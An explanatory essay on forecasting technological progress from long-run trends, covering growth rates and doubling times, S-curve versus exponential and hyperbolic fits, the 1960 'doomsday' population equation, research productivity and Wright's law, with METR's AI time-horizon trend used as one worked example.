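# Forecasting the pace of technological change from long-run trends

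## How a long-run trend is turned into a forecast

Many technologies improve by a nearly constant percentage each year, and some have done so for a century. The best-known case is Moore's law. In 1965 the engineer Gordon Moore observed that the number of components on a computer chip was doubling at regular intervals, and predicted that the doubling would continue. Forecasters use these trends to estimate how good or cheap a technology will be some years ahead, and to judge whether a spell of unusually fast or slow change will last.

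The method is usually called trend extrapolation. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (Tsai, Berleant and colleagues, 2023) describes it as fitting a curve to historical data, then extending the curve into the future. The US National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) lists extrapolation as one of four families of forecasting methods, alongside expert judgement, models and scenarios. It dates the discipline of technology forecasting to the years after the Second World War, when the US government wanted to know which technologies would matter militarily.

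Extending a trend line is easier than justifying the resulting forecast, and the justification starts with what the line measures.

### Measure, growth rate and doubling time

A measure is a quantity that people track over time as a sign of technological progress, such as cost per watt or output per hour. Here is an invented one, the amount of light that a dollar's worth of lamp gives:

| Year | Light per dollar | Gain since the row above | Logarithm (base 10) |
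|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 100 | – | 2.0 |
| 2003 | 200 | 100 | 2.3 |
| 2006 | 400 | 200 | 2.6 |
| 2009 | 800 | 400 | 2.9 |
| 2012 | 1,600 | 800 | 3.2 |

The lamps' doubling time is three years. Their growth rate, meaning the proportional change per year, is 26%, because 1.26 cubed is almost exactly 2. *Decomposition and Analysis of Technological domains for better understanding of Technological Structure* (2016) gives the general formula as q = q₀·exp(k(t − t₀)), where q is performance in year t, q₀ is performance in a reference year t₀, and k is a constant. The doubling time is 0.693 divided by k. For the lamps, k is 0.231, which compounds to 26% a year. At slow rates, k and the annual percentage are almost equal (a k of 0.03 compounds to 3.05%), and a forecaster can use either as the growth rate if the two are not mixed.

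On an ordinary graph, the lamps seem to improve very little until about 2006 and then improve rapidly. On a logarithmic scale, where equal ratios take up equal heights, the same figures form a straight line whose slope is the growth rate. In *A functional approach for studying technological progress* (2008), the MIT researchers Heebyung Koh and Christopher Magee collected more than a century of data on energy technology. On a linear plot of their battery storage data, all the progress seemed to have come since about 1970. The logarithmic plot showed clear earlier progress at a consistent rate.

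*Data-Driven Investment Decision-Making* (2018) cites improvement rates ranging from 3.1% to 65% a year across technologies, with each technology's own rate roughly constant over time. Performance takes more than twenty years to double at the slowest rate and less than a year and a half at the fastest.

### What "continuity" means

A measure shows continuity when it stays close to the path implied by its past growth rate. People use the word for three different things, and a measure can have one without the others.

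Extending a trend into the future assumes that the trend will not jump. Suppose a measure of lamp technology has been doubling every three years and is on course to reach 1,600 in 2012. A new kind of lamp arrives that year and raises it to 3,200, after which it goes on doubling every three years. That sudden rise is a jump, or discontinuity. Forecasters measure a jump by how many years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate, so this is a three-year jump.

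Another is the absence of a turning point, which is a lasting change in the growth rate (statisticians call it a structural break). Suppose no new lamp arrives, but the doubling time falls to 18 months from 2009. The measure again reaches 3,200 in 2012, but without a sudden rise. Someone who has only the figures for 2009 and 2012 cannot tell whether there was a jump or a turning point. The 2015 figure shows which occurred, because it is 6,400 after the jump and 12,800 after the turning point.

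Finally, people use "continuous" more loosely for a measure whose forecasts have small errors. If figures bounce 40% above and below an unchanged trend line, next year's forecast will be far off, even though neither the level nor the growth rate has changed lastingly. A real turning point, however, can go unnoticed for years. If the lamps' growth slips from 26% to 24% a year, a forecast at the old rate is under 2% too high after one year and 17% too high after ten.

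Koh and Magee call the long record of energy technology "continual—if not continuous". They see at least a significant change of slope, and perhaps a modest jump, when electric power lines replaced ropes, belts and shafts. They could not find enough data on nineteenth-century mechanical transmission to measure the change, so their evidence for a smooth trend is weakest where a break is most likely.

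### The inference and its premises

Written out, the argument from a trend to a forecast runs like this:

1. The measure has grown at a steady rate.
2. The causes of that growth will hold over the forecast period.
3. The measure tracks the change that the forecaster cares about.
4. So that change will continue at its past pace.

"Pace" in the conclusion means a constant percentage increase each year, so the yearly gain keeps growing. The lamps improved at the same rate throughout, but gained 100 units in their first three years and 800 in their last three. Even at 3.5% a year, which is typical of the slower energy technologies, the yearly gain grows about elevenfold over seventy years. Koh and Magee suggest this may be why people so often feel change is speeding up.

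The premise that past growth was steady can be checked only for technologies with long-run data. Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020) count reliable long-run measures for more than 30 technological fields, which together cover less than 15% of US patents, and note that such measures have rarely, if ever, existed in software and clinical medicine. The gaps are probably not random. Koh and Magee had more trouble finding measures for energy than for information technology, and they think slow progress is the reason, since nobody needs to track closely what hardly changes. A general claim that technologies improve steadily is therefore based on the ones that people found worth measuring.

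An average rate can also be mistaken for a steady one. Koh and Magee's fitted line for engine power per dollar rises by 6.4% a year from 1896 to 2002, but they saw very little progress in the last sixty years of that period. A forecaster who used the fitted rate without looking at the graph would have extended a trend that had nearly stopped decades earlier.

Measurement error does less harm to growth rates than one might expect. The research organisation METR measures AI capability by time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. This requires knowing how long each task takes a person, but METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. It describes the trend as somewhat sensitive to which tasks are in the set. The pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness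 check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the calculation with the uncertainty in those human times included. A systematic error could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. This is because an error that multiplies every point by the same number moves the line on a logarithmic scale up or down without changing its slope. The slope changes only if the error grows along the line. ErnestScribbler notes that this could have happened if METR timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, which the available data could not rule out.

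No amount of past data can establish the premise about causes, because that premise is about the future. The National Research Council warns that forecasters must consider the forces that shaped a trend, and that extrapolation gets harder if those forces change substantially. A graph plotted against time does not show those forces. Magee, Basnet and colleagues (2016), in *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance*, point to the choice between time and measures of effort, such as cumulative production, as the variable that progress depends on. If a product gets 20% cheaper with every doubling of cumulative production, and that doubling takes two years, the price falls steadily over time, but time is only a proxy for production. If the doubling starts to take four years, the price falls half as fast, even though the link between production and price is unchanged.

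The measure being forecast may not track the change of interest. Koh and Magee distinguish technical capability from economic impact, and economic impact from social change. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon of eight hours would not mean that AI can automate all jobs, so even an accurate forecast of the horizon can lead to a wrong forecast of employment. The tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, they come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and the human times are those of a newcomer who lacks an employee's background knowledge.

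### Continuity depends on the measure

The same history can look smooth or broken depending on what the forecaster plots. Koh and Magee therefore track functions, such as storing, transporting or transforming energy or information, rather than individual devices. Each measure divides something people want by something they have to give up for it. For energy storage, the measures are watt-hours per litre, per kilogram and per dollar. For transport, the basic measure is watts multiplied by kilometres. Each data point is the best value available in its period, so the series switches to a new device when that device takes the lead.

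A functional measure can keep growing after one technology levels off. When the capability of alternating-current power lines levelled off, high-voltage direct-current lines took over with no apparent break, and power multiplied by distance grew by an average of 13.2% a year from 1889 to 2005. Anyone who tracked only the alternating-current lines would have reported the end of a trend. The energy batteries store per kilogram grew along a single trend of 2.8% a year from lead-acid to lithium-polymer. Of the fourteen functional measures for energy and information that Koh and Magee examined, only engine power per dollar showed a clear sign of levelling off.

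Some of the trend's smoothness comes from the method. A series made only of record values cannot fall, and when the data points are years apart, a sudden jump between two of them looks like gradual improvement. Large jumps would still be visible, but there are few possible examples in more than a century of changing devices.

Measuring a function such as calculation, rather than a single device, also gives the forecaster a longer record. In 1965, Moore had only a few years of data on integrated circuits. *Progress towards a “more useful theory” of Engineering Innovation* (Magee, 2008) argues that his prediction continued about fifty years of earlier progress in calculation by other machines, which Moore presumably did not know about. Given that longer record, his seemingly bold prediction was fairly conservative.

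Functional measures are not always steady. Capacitors store about 100 times less energy per kilogram than batteries in Koh and Magee's data, but they have improved by 14.8% a year against the batteries' 2.8%. If both rates held, capacitors would catch up in about forty years, and growth in the functional measure would then rise from 2.8% to 14.8% a year even though neither device had changed its pace. A forecaster who has chosen a function must also choose how to measure it, and this affects the growth rate. For the power lines, the rate is 13.2% for performance alone but 4.3% for performance divided by cost. Koh and Magee concede that for energy, unlike information, no single rate describes a function.

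The scale of a measure matters as much as what it measures. Percentages are the most common problem because they have an upper limit. In Koh and Magee's data, the efficiency of heat engines rose by about 1.3% a year, and steam turbines had reached about 40% by 2000. At that rate, turbines would turn all their heat into work around 2071, which is physically impossible.

Test scores have the same ceiling, and a standard remedy is to convert them to log-odds. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. Here is an invented machine whose log-odds on some test rise by exactly one each year:

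| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Score | 2% | 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% | 98% |

The score barely changes for two years, jumps from 12% to 88% in four years, and then stalls, while the log-odds rise steadily throughout. METR gets around the score's ceiling in a related way. For each AI model, it fits a logistic curve, the S-shape in the bottom row of the table, to the chance of success at each task length, then finds the length at which that chance is 50%. Task length has no upper limit, so it can keep doubling after the score on one-hour tasks has reached its maximum.

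A true break in level will show on any reasonable scale, but a change in growth rate may not, because rescaling the axis can straighten a bend or create one. Almost any rising curve is a straight line on some scale, so straightness is weak evidence if the forecaster chose the scale after seeing the data. The scale should instead suit the forecast's use. If a factory can only use a machine that is more than 90% reliable, year seven in the table marks an abrupt change for that factory, however smoothly the log-odds rose, and the percentage is the right measure.

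### How far a small difference in rate carries

Because growth compounds, a modest difference in the assumed rate produces a large difference in the forecast. METR's original time horizon data, for 2019 to 2025, showed a doubling about every 7 months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives a more recent figure of 3.6 months. At the slower rate, a year contains 12/7, or about 1.7, doublings, which multiply the measure by about 3.3. At the faster rate, a year contains 12/3.6, or about 3.3, doublings, which multiply it by about 10. After two years the factors are about 11 and 102, so two forecasters who start from the same point but use different rates are more than ninefold apart.

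The gap between them doubles every 7.4 months. Within nine months it exceeds the 2.3-fold error in level that ErnestScribbler found possible, and after five years it is more than 270-fold. The gap grows more slowly for technologies that improve more slowly. Koh and Magee's estimate for power lines per dollar is 4.3% a year, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.1% to 6.5%, and forecasts made from the two ends of that interval take about fifty years to differ eightfold.

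## Steady, accelerating and levelling growth

Some measures grow by a constant percentage, some grow by a constant amount, some slow down towards a ceiling, and some speed up. The table gives the four standard curves, where N is the level of the measure, N₀ is its level at the start, t is the number of years since then, and b, r and C are constants.

| Curve | Increase per year | Level after t years | Growth rate |
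|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | b | N₀ + bt | b/N, falls as N rises |
| Exponential | rN | N₀·exp(rt) | r, constant |
| S-curve (logistic) | rN(1 − N/C) | C / [(C/N₀ − 1)·exp(−rt) + 1] | falls to zero at the ceiling C |
| Hyperbolic | rN(1 + N/C) | C / [(C/N₀ + 1)·exp(−rt) − 1] | rises without limit |

The equations for exponential, S-curve and hyperbolic growth are closely related. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, traces the exponential equation to Thomas Malthus and the S-curve to Pierre Verhulst, who subtracted a term from Malthus's equation to account for a growing population exhausting its resources. Changing the sign of Verhulst's term from minus to plus produces hyperbolic growth. While N is small compared with C, that term is close to zero, so early data contain almost no information about its sign.

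Here is an invented measure that starts at 1 and doubles in about three years, with C set at 100:

| Year | Linear | S-curve | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.0 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 3 | 3.9 | 4 | 4.1 |
| 9 | 4 | 7.5 | 8 | 8.6 |
| 12 | 5 | 13.9 | 16 | 18.8 |
| 18 | 7 | 39 | 64 | 173 |
| 21 | 8 | 56 | 128 | infinite since year 20 |

All four curves have the same value in year 3. The linear curve soon falls below the others, but in year 9 the S-curve and the hyperbolic curve are still within 8% of the exponential.

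In practice the difference is even harder to see, because a forecaster has to estimate the growth rate from the same data. An exponential with a doubling time of 3.1 years instead of 3 stays within 2% of the S-curve for the first nine years. By year 30, the exponential has reached about 820 and the S-curve 91.

### Estimating a ceiling too early

A forecaster who expects an S-curve may try to estimate its ceiling from the data. Three equally spaced readings determine a logistic curve exactly, so a simple example can show how a small error affects the estimate. Suppose the true ceiling is 100, as in the table above, and the forecaster uses the first reading, the latest one and one midway between them. The latest reading is off by 5% and the other two are correct.

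| Year of latest reading | True level | Estimated ceiling if the reading is 5% low | Estimated ceiling if the reading is 5% high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 7.5 | 38 | none |
| 12 | 13.9 | 60 | 258 |
| 18 | 39 | 85 | 119 |
| 24 | 72 | 92 | 108 |

If the reading in year 9 is 5% too high, the best-fitting curve is hyperbolic and has no ceiling. More readings would narrow these ranges, but the evidence for a ceiling is the slowdown it causes, and by year 9 growth has hardly slowed. The estimate of the ceiling doesn't settle until most of the growth is over.

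This problem affects only ceilings that forecasters estimate from the curve itself. The 100% limit on the efficiency of a heat engine comes from physics, and a forecaster could have used it in 1900.

### Constant percentages or constant amounts

US income per person is the classic example of steady exponential growth. In *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models* (1995), the economist Charles Jones fitted a straight line to the logarithm of income per person, using data only up to 1929, and extended it to the late 1980s. The line came close to the actual level. This is a demanding test of the average growth rate, since an error of a tenth of a percentage point a year would have put the forecast about 6% off by then. It is a much weaker test of the forecast's accuracy in the years in between. In 1933, US income per person was more than a quarter below its 1929 level, and the forecast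 would have looked like a failure.

In *Additive Growth*, the economist Thomas Philippon (2022) argues that total factor productivity (TFP) rises by a constant amount each year, not exponentially, so its growth rate falls as its level rises. TFP is the output that an economy gets from a given combination of labour and capital, and economists use it as a rough gauge of technology. If TFP starts out growing at 2% a year, over fifty years it would rise 2.7-fold with exponential growth and twofold with additive growth.

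In *Is Growth Additive?*, Callum Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) tested the idea by fitting both curves to US TFP data for 1947–1983 and using them to predict 1984–2019. Actual TFP fell well short of the exponential and stayed close to the straight line. If TFP in 1947 is set to 1, it has risen by about 0.025 a year since, which was 2.5% growth at the start, 1.25% after forty years and 1% after sixty. On this account, the slowdown in US productivity growth that has long puzzled economists is a fall in the percentage rate, while the amount added each year has stayed about the same.

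On the same figures, the early data could have done little to distinguish linear from exponential growth. A line that rises by 0.025 a year goes from 1 in 1947 to 1.9 in 1983. An exponential through the same two points never differs from the line by more than about 5% between those years. By 2019, the line reaches 2.8 and the exponential 3.6.

Jones and colleagues estimate that a forecaster who already knows the initial growth rate could distinguish additive from exponential growth after about ten years, if growth starts at 2% a year and the measurements have random errors of 1%. Their full test took far longer to distinguish the two. For each year from 1890, they calculated how likely the country's actual TFP ten years later was under each model. The evidence was inconclusive up to 1960, began to favour the additive model in the late 1960s, and was overwhelming by 2022. In most of the 23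 countries they also examined, the additive model forecast better, and the exponential model's ten-year errors were 30% to 60% larger.

One serious objection to the additive model is that the increment it assumes is constant has changed. In the US data it more than tripled between the 1930s and 1950, which neither model could have predicted. Philippon finds earlier changes in the late 1600s and the early 1800s. Over centuries, a series of straight lines, each steeper than the one before, looks a lot like an exponential. The additive model is therefore most useful between breaks, and a forecast for 2100 depends on whether another break occurs before then.

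Second, growth may not be linear even though the linear model outperformed the exponential one. Jones and colleagues call the linear process a useful approximation and say they could not reject a curve that bends upwards more gently than an exponential. The linear model still did better when they allowed the exponential's growth rate to drift over time.

Two things help reconcile their result with Charles Jones's. First, income per person also depends on capital, which accumulates as productivity rises, so steady additions to TFP make output per worker curve upward. Second, his period includes the break of the 1930s. If the percentage growth rate falls before a break, jumps at the break and then falls again, growth can look steady on average over the whole period.

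### A forecast of infinity

The best-known forecast from accelerating growth concerns population. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, calculated that the number of people in the world would become infinite in late 2026. They started from the S-curve, which fits fruit flies in milk bottles because crowded flies compete with each other. Humans communicate and cooperate, they argued, so a larger population might be better at overcoming its environment. They therefore let the growth rate rise with the size of the population:

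dN/dt = aN^(1+k), with a and k both greater than zero.

Dividing both sides by N^(1+k) and integrating gives

1/N^k = 1/N₀^k − kat.

The right-hand side falls linearly and reaches zero at time t* = 1/(k·a·N₀^k), when 1/N^k is zero and N is therefore infinite. Before then, N = [ka(t* − t)]^(−1/k).

When k is positive, N becomes infinite on a particular date, because each doubling of N multiplies the growth rate by 2^k and makes the next doubling quicker. If k is 1 and the first doubling takes 40 years, the next takes 20, then 10, then 5, and infinitely many doublings fit into 80 years. If k is zero, every doubling takes equally long and the growth is exponential.

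Von Foerster and colleagues fitted the curve to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958. They found a k of almost exactly 1 (their own constant, the inverse of this k, was 0.990). In their formula, population equals 179 billion divided by the 0.99th power of the number of years left. The typical error was 7%. They calculated the date as 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years, and settled on Friday 13 November, von Foerster's birthday.

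They defended the curve by arguing that Charlemagne, using the data available in his day, could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. This shows only that the curve described the past consistently, because all three would have been extrapolating into centuries when whatever drove the acceleration was still at work.

Demographers objected to the paper on the grounds that a population cannot double in less than the nine months of a pregnancy, according to a report in *Science* excerpted in Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026). This objection is correct but weak, because the formula's doubling time is about half the time left until its predicted date and does not fall below nine months until 2025. A stronger objection is that the formula requires growth of 4% a year by about 2002,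 which few countries have ever sustained through births alone. The public health expert Harold Dorn predicted in 1962 that the forecast would prove unreliable in record time.

Dorn was wrong about that. Stuart Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists two later checks in *Science* that found the population on or ahead of the curve: James Serrin's *Is Doomsday on Target?* (1975) and Umpleby's own *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule* (1987). In *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, Willms finds the population still slightly ahead in 1994. The table compares the 1960 formula with rounded population figures.

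| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| 1994 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2023 | 47 | 8.1 |

The checks of 1975 and 1987 compared population levels, which hid the turning point in growth. Shendruk (2026) points out in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that population growth had already peaked in the 1960s. Between 1975 and 1987 the formula required average growth of 2.2% a year, and actual growth was below 2%. Population was still ahead of the forecast only because of a lead it had built up earlier, which was shrinking. Comparing growth rates in 1987 would have shown the forecast failing several years before population fell below it.

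The growth rate fell because people had fewer children. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to do so. The hyperbolic curve depended on a loop in which more people produced better technology, which then supported more people. In the twentieth century, families in richer countries stopped using extra resources to raise more children, and the rest of the world increasingly followed. On November 13, 2026, there were about 8.3 billion people, according to UN data cited in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026).

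It is debatable whether this counts as a failed forecast. According to the 1960 paper's subtitle, population will approach infinity *if* it grows as it has in the past. The last section proposes a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism to hold population constant by cutting the birth rate to about half. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, takes that section as evidence that von Foerster never believed in the date, which seems a fair reading. By Shendruk's account, the global birth rate is now roughly half what it was in 1960, so the proposed cut has largely happened, mostly without the organised effort that the authors thought would be extraordinarily difficult. The curve was still a bad guide to the population of 2026, whatever its authors believed.

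Correcting the curve requires estimating a ceiling, which is difficult. Willms replaces it with a levelling curve that has five adjustable constants, and uses the new curve to predict how many people the planet can support. Yakovenko smooths the hyperbolic curve so that population peaks at 8.23 billion in 2030. The UN figure for 2026 is already higher, although Yakovenko used World Bank data, which are slightly lower than the UN's.

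### One accelerating curve or a series of steps

Yakovenko's longer data series is also evidence against a single law holding for two thousand years. If growth is hyperbolic with k equal to 1, 1/N plotted against time is a straight line. Yakovenko finds such a line only from about 1700 to 2000. A separate, slower curve fits the earlier millennia, and the number of people added each year roughly quadrupled at the transition between the two. Yakovenko attributes the change to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. Growth over the very long run might therefore be one smooth acceleration or a few steady periods with abrupt changes between them.

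The same ambiguity appears in technology. Kott, Perconti and Leslie (2019), in *Discovering a Regularity*, fitted five curves to about 800 years of infantry weapons, from longbows to assault rifles. One was a plain exponential, three accelerated smoothly, and one was two exponentials joined at 1832. They warn that assuming an exponential in advance can mislead, and report that progress accelerated. But no single performance measure grew regularly over the period, so they combined range, rate of fire, projectile mass and muzzle velocity into one, choosing the weights in the same procedure that compared the curves. Since they were looking for a combination that grew regularly, the regularity they found is weak evidence about weapons in general.

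*Long-Term Growth As a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), by the economist Robin Hanson, argues that world output has grown in steps, through three periods of exponential growth that Hanson calls modes. Output doubled about every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming, and the industrial mode has a doubling time of 6.3 years. The world economy as a whole has grown more slowly than that because, in Hanson's model, the industrial mode has not yet fully taken over. The doubling time shrank by a factor of about 250 at the first transition and about 140 at the second. Another change of that size would give an economy that doubles every nine to sixteen days. Output grew by a factor of a few hundred in each mode before the next arrived, and Hanson concluded that this pattern weakly suggests a new mode within the next century.

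"Weakly" is the right word, because the pattern consists of two transitions. Nothing in the fitted curves explains why a third should happen.

David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) treats the same history as one continuous acceleration. Roodman, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, started from an equation like von Foerster's, in which growth speeds up as output rises, and added random shocks. Von Foerster's version treats any departure from its fixed curve as an error, but in Roodman's a plague or a good century shifts the whole future path, so the model gives a range of possible dates for infinite output instead of one. Fitted to estimates of world output since 10,000 BCE, the model gives a median date of 2047. Roodman does not expect infinite output, and takes the result as a sign that the world economy may be less stable than a century of steady growth suggests.

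Growth in world output has not accelerated since the middle of the twentieth century. In Hanson's model, growth does not accelerate within a mode, so this is no guide to when the next mode will begin. For Roodman, it counts as evidence against his model, which would have predicted faster growth in recent decades, and slower growth in the nineteenth century, than the world had. A forecaster who finds Roodman's equation convincing should therefore want a reason to think that the feedback between output and innovation will strengthen again.

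Both models also rely on figures for periods when nobody was measuring output. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel argues that these figures are too unreliable to show whether growth was speeding up before the Industrial Revolution. Estimates of ancient output typically multiply a rough guess at the population by an assumed income close to subsistence. The errors can easily be larger than the differences in growth rate between slowly accelerating growth and slow, constant growth. The data are compatible with many centuries of slow growth with no particular trend, followed by a single large increase in the growth rate.

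This objection weakens Roodman's argument more than Hanson's. Roodman's smooth acceleration over twelve thousand years depends on the early figures being roughly right, while at least one of Hanson's transitions, the Industrial Revolution, appears in any version of the data. But without the early figures, Hanson has only one well-measured transition, which is not enough to estimate how often transitions occur.

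## Why rates of progress stay steady and what ends them

Forecasters who extrapolate a trend assume that whatever caused past growth will keep causing growth. They have usually measured the trend far more carefully than its causes. Researchers have proposed several causes: rising research effort, industry targets that companies work to meet, learning from production, and new technologies replacing old ones. A technology can benefit from all of these at once.

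### More researchers, harder discoveries

The best-documented case is the computer chip. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, split growth into two factors:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers.

The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since 1971, a continuous growth rate of 35% a year (the k of the lamp example). If research productivity had been constant, a constant number of researchers could have sustained this rate. Bloom and colleagues added up the relevant research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers, then divided the total by the average income of college-educated men to get the number of researchers the money could have hired. That number rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014 while the growth rate of chip density barely changed, so research productivity fell 18-fold, or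 6.8% a year.

The size of the fall depends on whose research is counted. The most conservative count gives a factor of 8. Counting Intel alone gives 347, mostly because Intel was new in 1971 and had only 0.4% of the industry's research spending. The Intel figure shows the method's main risk, that leaving out early firms makes the increase in research look too large. The economists included many companies that are no longer prominent, and a factor of 8 would still be a steep decline.

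They found the same pattern in crop yields, where research productivity fell by about 5% a year, and in the US economy as a whole. Research effort there has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, productivity growth has roughly halved, and research productivity has fallen 41-fold. The blog Nintil notes that a later study using the same method found a decline outside the US too.

A commentary in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* series objects to Bloom and colleagues' use of the word "harder". After 25 doublings, chips are about 32 million times as dense as they were in the early 1970s, so the next doubling will add about 32 million times as much density as the first. The commentary argues that it should surprise no one if this takes more people. By Bloom and colleagues' own figures, the number of transistors added per researcher rose more than 100,000-fold between 1971 and 2014. The objection is fair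 as a point about language, and they concede that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would be a more accurate title. But that is the question that matters to a forecaster extending an exponential.

### Why steady growth can need ever more researchers

Economists describe this with an ideas equation. Let A be the level of a technology and S the number of people working on it:

dA/dt = θ·A^(1−β)·S^λ.

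Here θ is a constant, and λ measures how much extra researchers add (it is below 1 if they duplicate each other's work). The remaining constant, β, measures how quickly discoveries get harder as the technology improves. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

g = θ·S^λ / A^β.

For g to stay constant, the top and bottom of the fraction must grow equally fast. If S grows at rate s, the top grows at λs and the bottom at βg. Setting them equal gives

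g = (λ/β)·s.

If β is zero, a fixed number of researchers produces exponential growth forever, but if β is positive, the number of researchers must grow exponentially to keep the technology growing exponentially. With β equal to 1, a fixed number of researchers would produce the additive growth that Philippon finds in US productivity. Since US research effort has risen steeply, the equation can match Philippon's finding only if β is above 1.

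For chips, g is 0.35 and s is 0.068. With λ set to 1, β is about 0.19, so each doubling of density requires 14% more researchers to keep up the pace.

Now suppose that growth in chip research halves, from 6.8% to 3.4% a year. The formula gives a new long-run growth rate of 17.5%, with a doubling time of four years instead of two. But the change is slow to arrive:

| Years after research growth halves | Growth rate of density | Doubling time (years) | Density compared with the old trend |
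|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | 2.0 | 100% |
| 5 | 30% | 2.3 | 88% |
| 10 | 27% | 2.6 | 64% |
| 20 | 23% | 3.0 | 24% |
| 40 | 20% | 3.5 | 1.6% |

After five years, density is only about four months behind schedule, a gap that is easy to dismiss as noise on a graph of density. The cause would have been visible in research budgets five years earlier. Even if research stopped growing altogether, the growth rate of density would take about 15 years to halve.

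The adjustment is slow because chip research grows slowly. In this equation, the faster the inputs grow, the faster the technology's growth approaches its new rate, so a slowdown would show up within months in a field whose inputs quadruple every year.

### Targets that companies work to meet

In the ideas equation, research effort is given and the growth rate follows from it. In the chip industry, the expected growth rate probably also determined some of the research effort. Bloom and colleagues note that research programmes often took the doubling of density as their target. From the 1990s, the industry also published roadmaps of what each new generation of chips would need and when. A chip factory depends on many suppliers, from makers of lithography machines to writers of design software. These suppliers benefit from working to a shared date, because they would have no buyers if they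 finished two years early and might lose the customer if they finished two years late. Their coordination around the forecast helps make it come true.

A target of this kind keeps growth steady because companies that fall behind spend more, and companies that are ahead have little reason to hurry. It also makes the trend a poor guide to future growth, because growth can stay on schedule while the cost of keeping it there rises. When companies decide that the next step isn't worth the money, growth could slow much more abruptly than it does in the table.

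Targets can't fully explain Moore's law, however. Calculating machines had already improved steadily for about fifty years before Moore made his prediction, as Magee points out, and nobody was following a roadmap then.

### Learning from production

In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright reported that the cost of building a given design of aeroplane fell as a power of the number already built. According to *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016), Wright's explanation was that workers gained experience with the manufacturing process and the materials, and got better tools. Wright's law, the generalisation to other products, is

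c = c₀·(Z/Z₀)^(−ω),

where c is the cost of one unit, Z is cumulative production (everything made so far), c₀ and Z₀ are their starting values, and ω measures how strongly costs respond. If costs fall 20% with each doubling of Z, ω is 0.32.

The formula does not mention time. Moore's law, in its general form, says that cost falls exponentially with time and does not mention production. In 1979 Sahal showed how the two are connected. If yearly production grows exponentially at rate r, then after a while cumulative production also grows at rate r, so that Z = Z₀·exp(rt). Substituting this into Wright's law gives

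c = c₀·exp(−ωrt),

which is Moore's law with costs falling at rate ωr. For a product with an ω of 0.32 whose cumulative production doubles every two years, costs fall by about 11% a year. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, checked the relation across many products and found that it holds well: dividing the rate at which costs fall by the growth rate of cumulative production gives roughly the measured ω.

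They also explain why the cost trend can be smooth even when factory output isn't. Cumulative production is a running total, so a bad year only slows its growth, and it fluctuates less than yearly output does.

While production grows exponentially, Wright's and Moore's laws give the same forecast, and they have predicted past costs almost equally well. Their forecasts differ when production growth changes. If the factories in the example stop expanding and make the same number of units every year, the next doubling of cumulative production takes 2.9 years instead of 2, the one after takes 5.8, and the third takes 11.5. Over those twenty years, Wright's law predicts that cost will fall by about half, while Moore's law predicts a fall of almost 90%.

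This matters for any product with a saturating market, provided that production causes the fall in cost. *Limits to green growth and the dynamics of innovation* (2019) cites the economist William Nordhaus for the view that causation runs both ways, since cheaper products sell more. Suppose a product's cost falls 10% a year solely because of university research. If each 1% fall in cost raises sales by 2%, production grows by 20% a year, and a graph of cost against cumulative production fits Wright's law perfectly, with cost dropping 29% per doubling. If a government subsidised production because of that graph, the subsidy would not reduce the cost.

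Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2022), in *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?*, avoided the problem by studying US military production in the Second World War, when orders depended on the war and not on price. They attributed about half of the fall in costs to experience and half to a trend that continued regardless of production. If that split applied to the factories above, ending their expansion would slow the fall in costs, but by less than Wright's law alone predicts.

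### One S-curve after another

A technology that has nearly reached its physical limit will not improve much however many people work on it. The usual explanation for trends that outlast single technologies is that each device follows its own S-curve, and a new one takes over when the old one levels off. For example, the trend Koh and Magee found for power lines continued without a break when the lines switched from alternating to direct current.

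If each new technology has ten times the maximum performance of the last, and a new one takes over every ten years, the best available performance grows tenfold per decade, or 26% a year. Growth is uneven within each decade but steady over a century. If one replacement is ten years late, performance stands still for most of that decade, and average growth over the forty years that include the delay drops from 26% to 19%.

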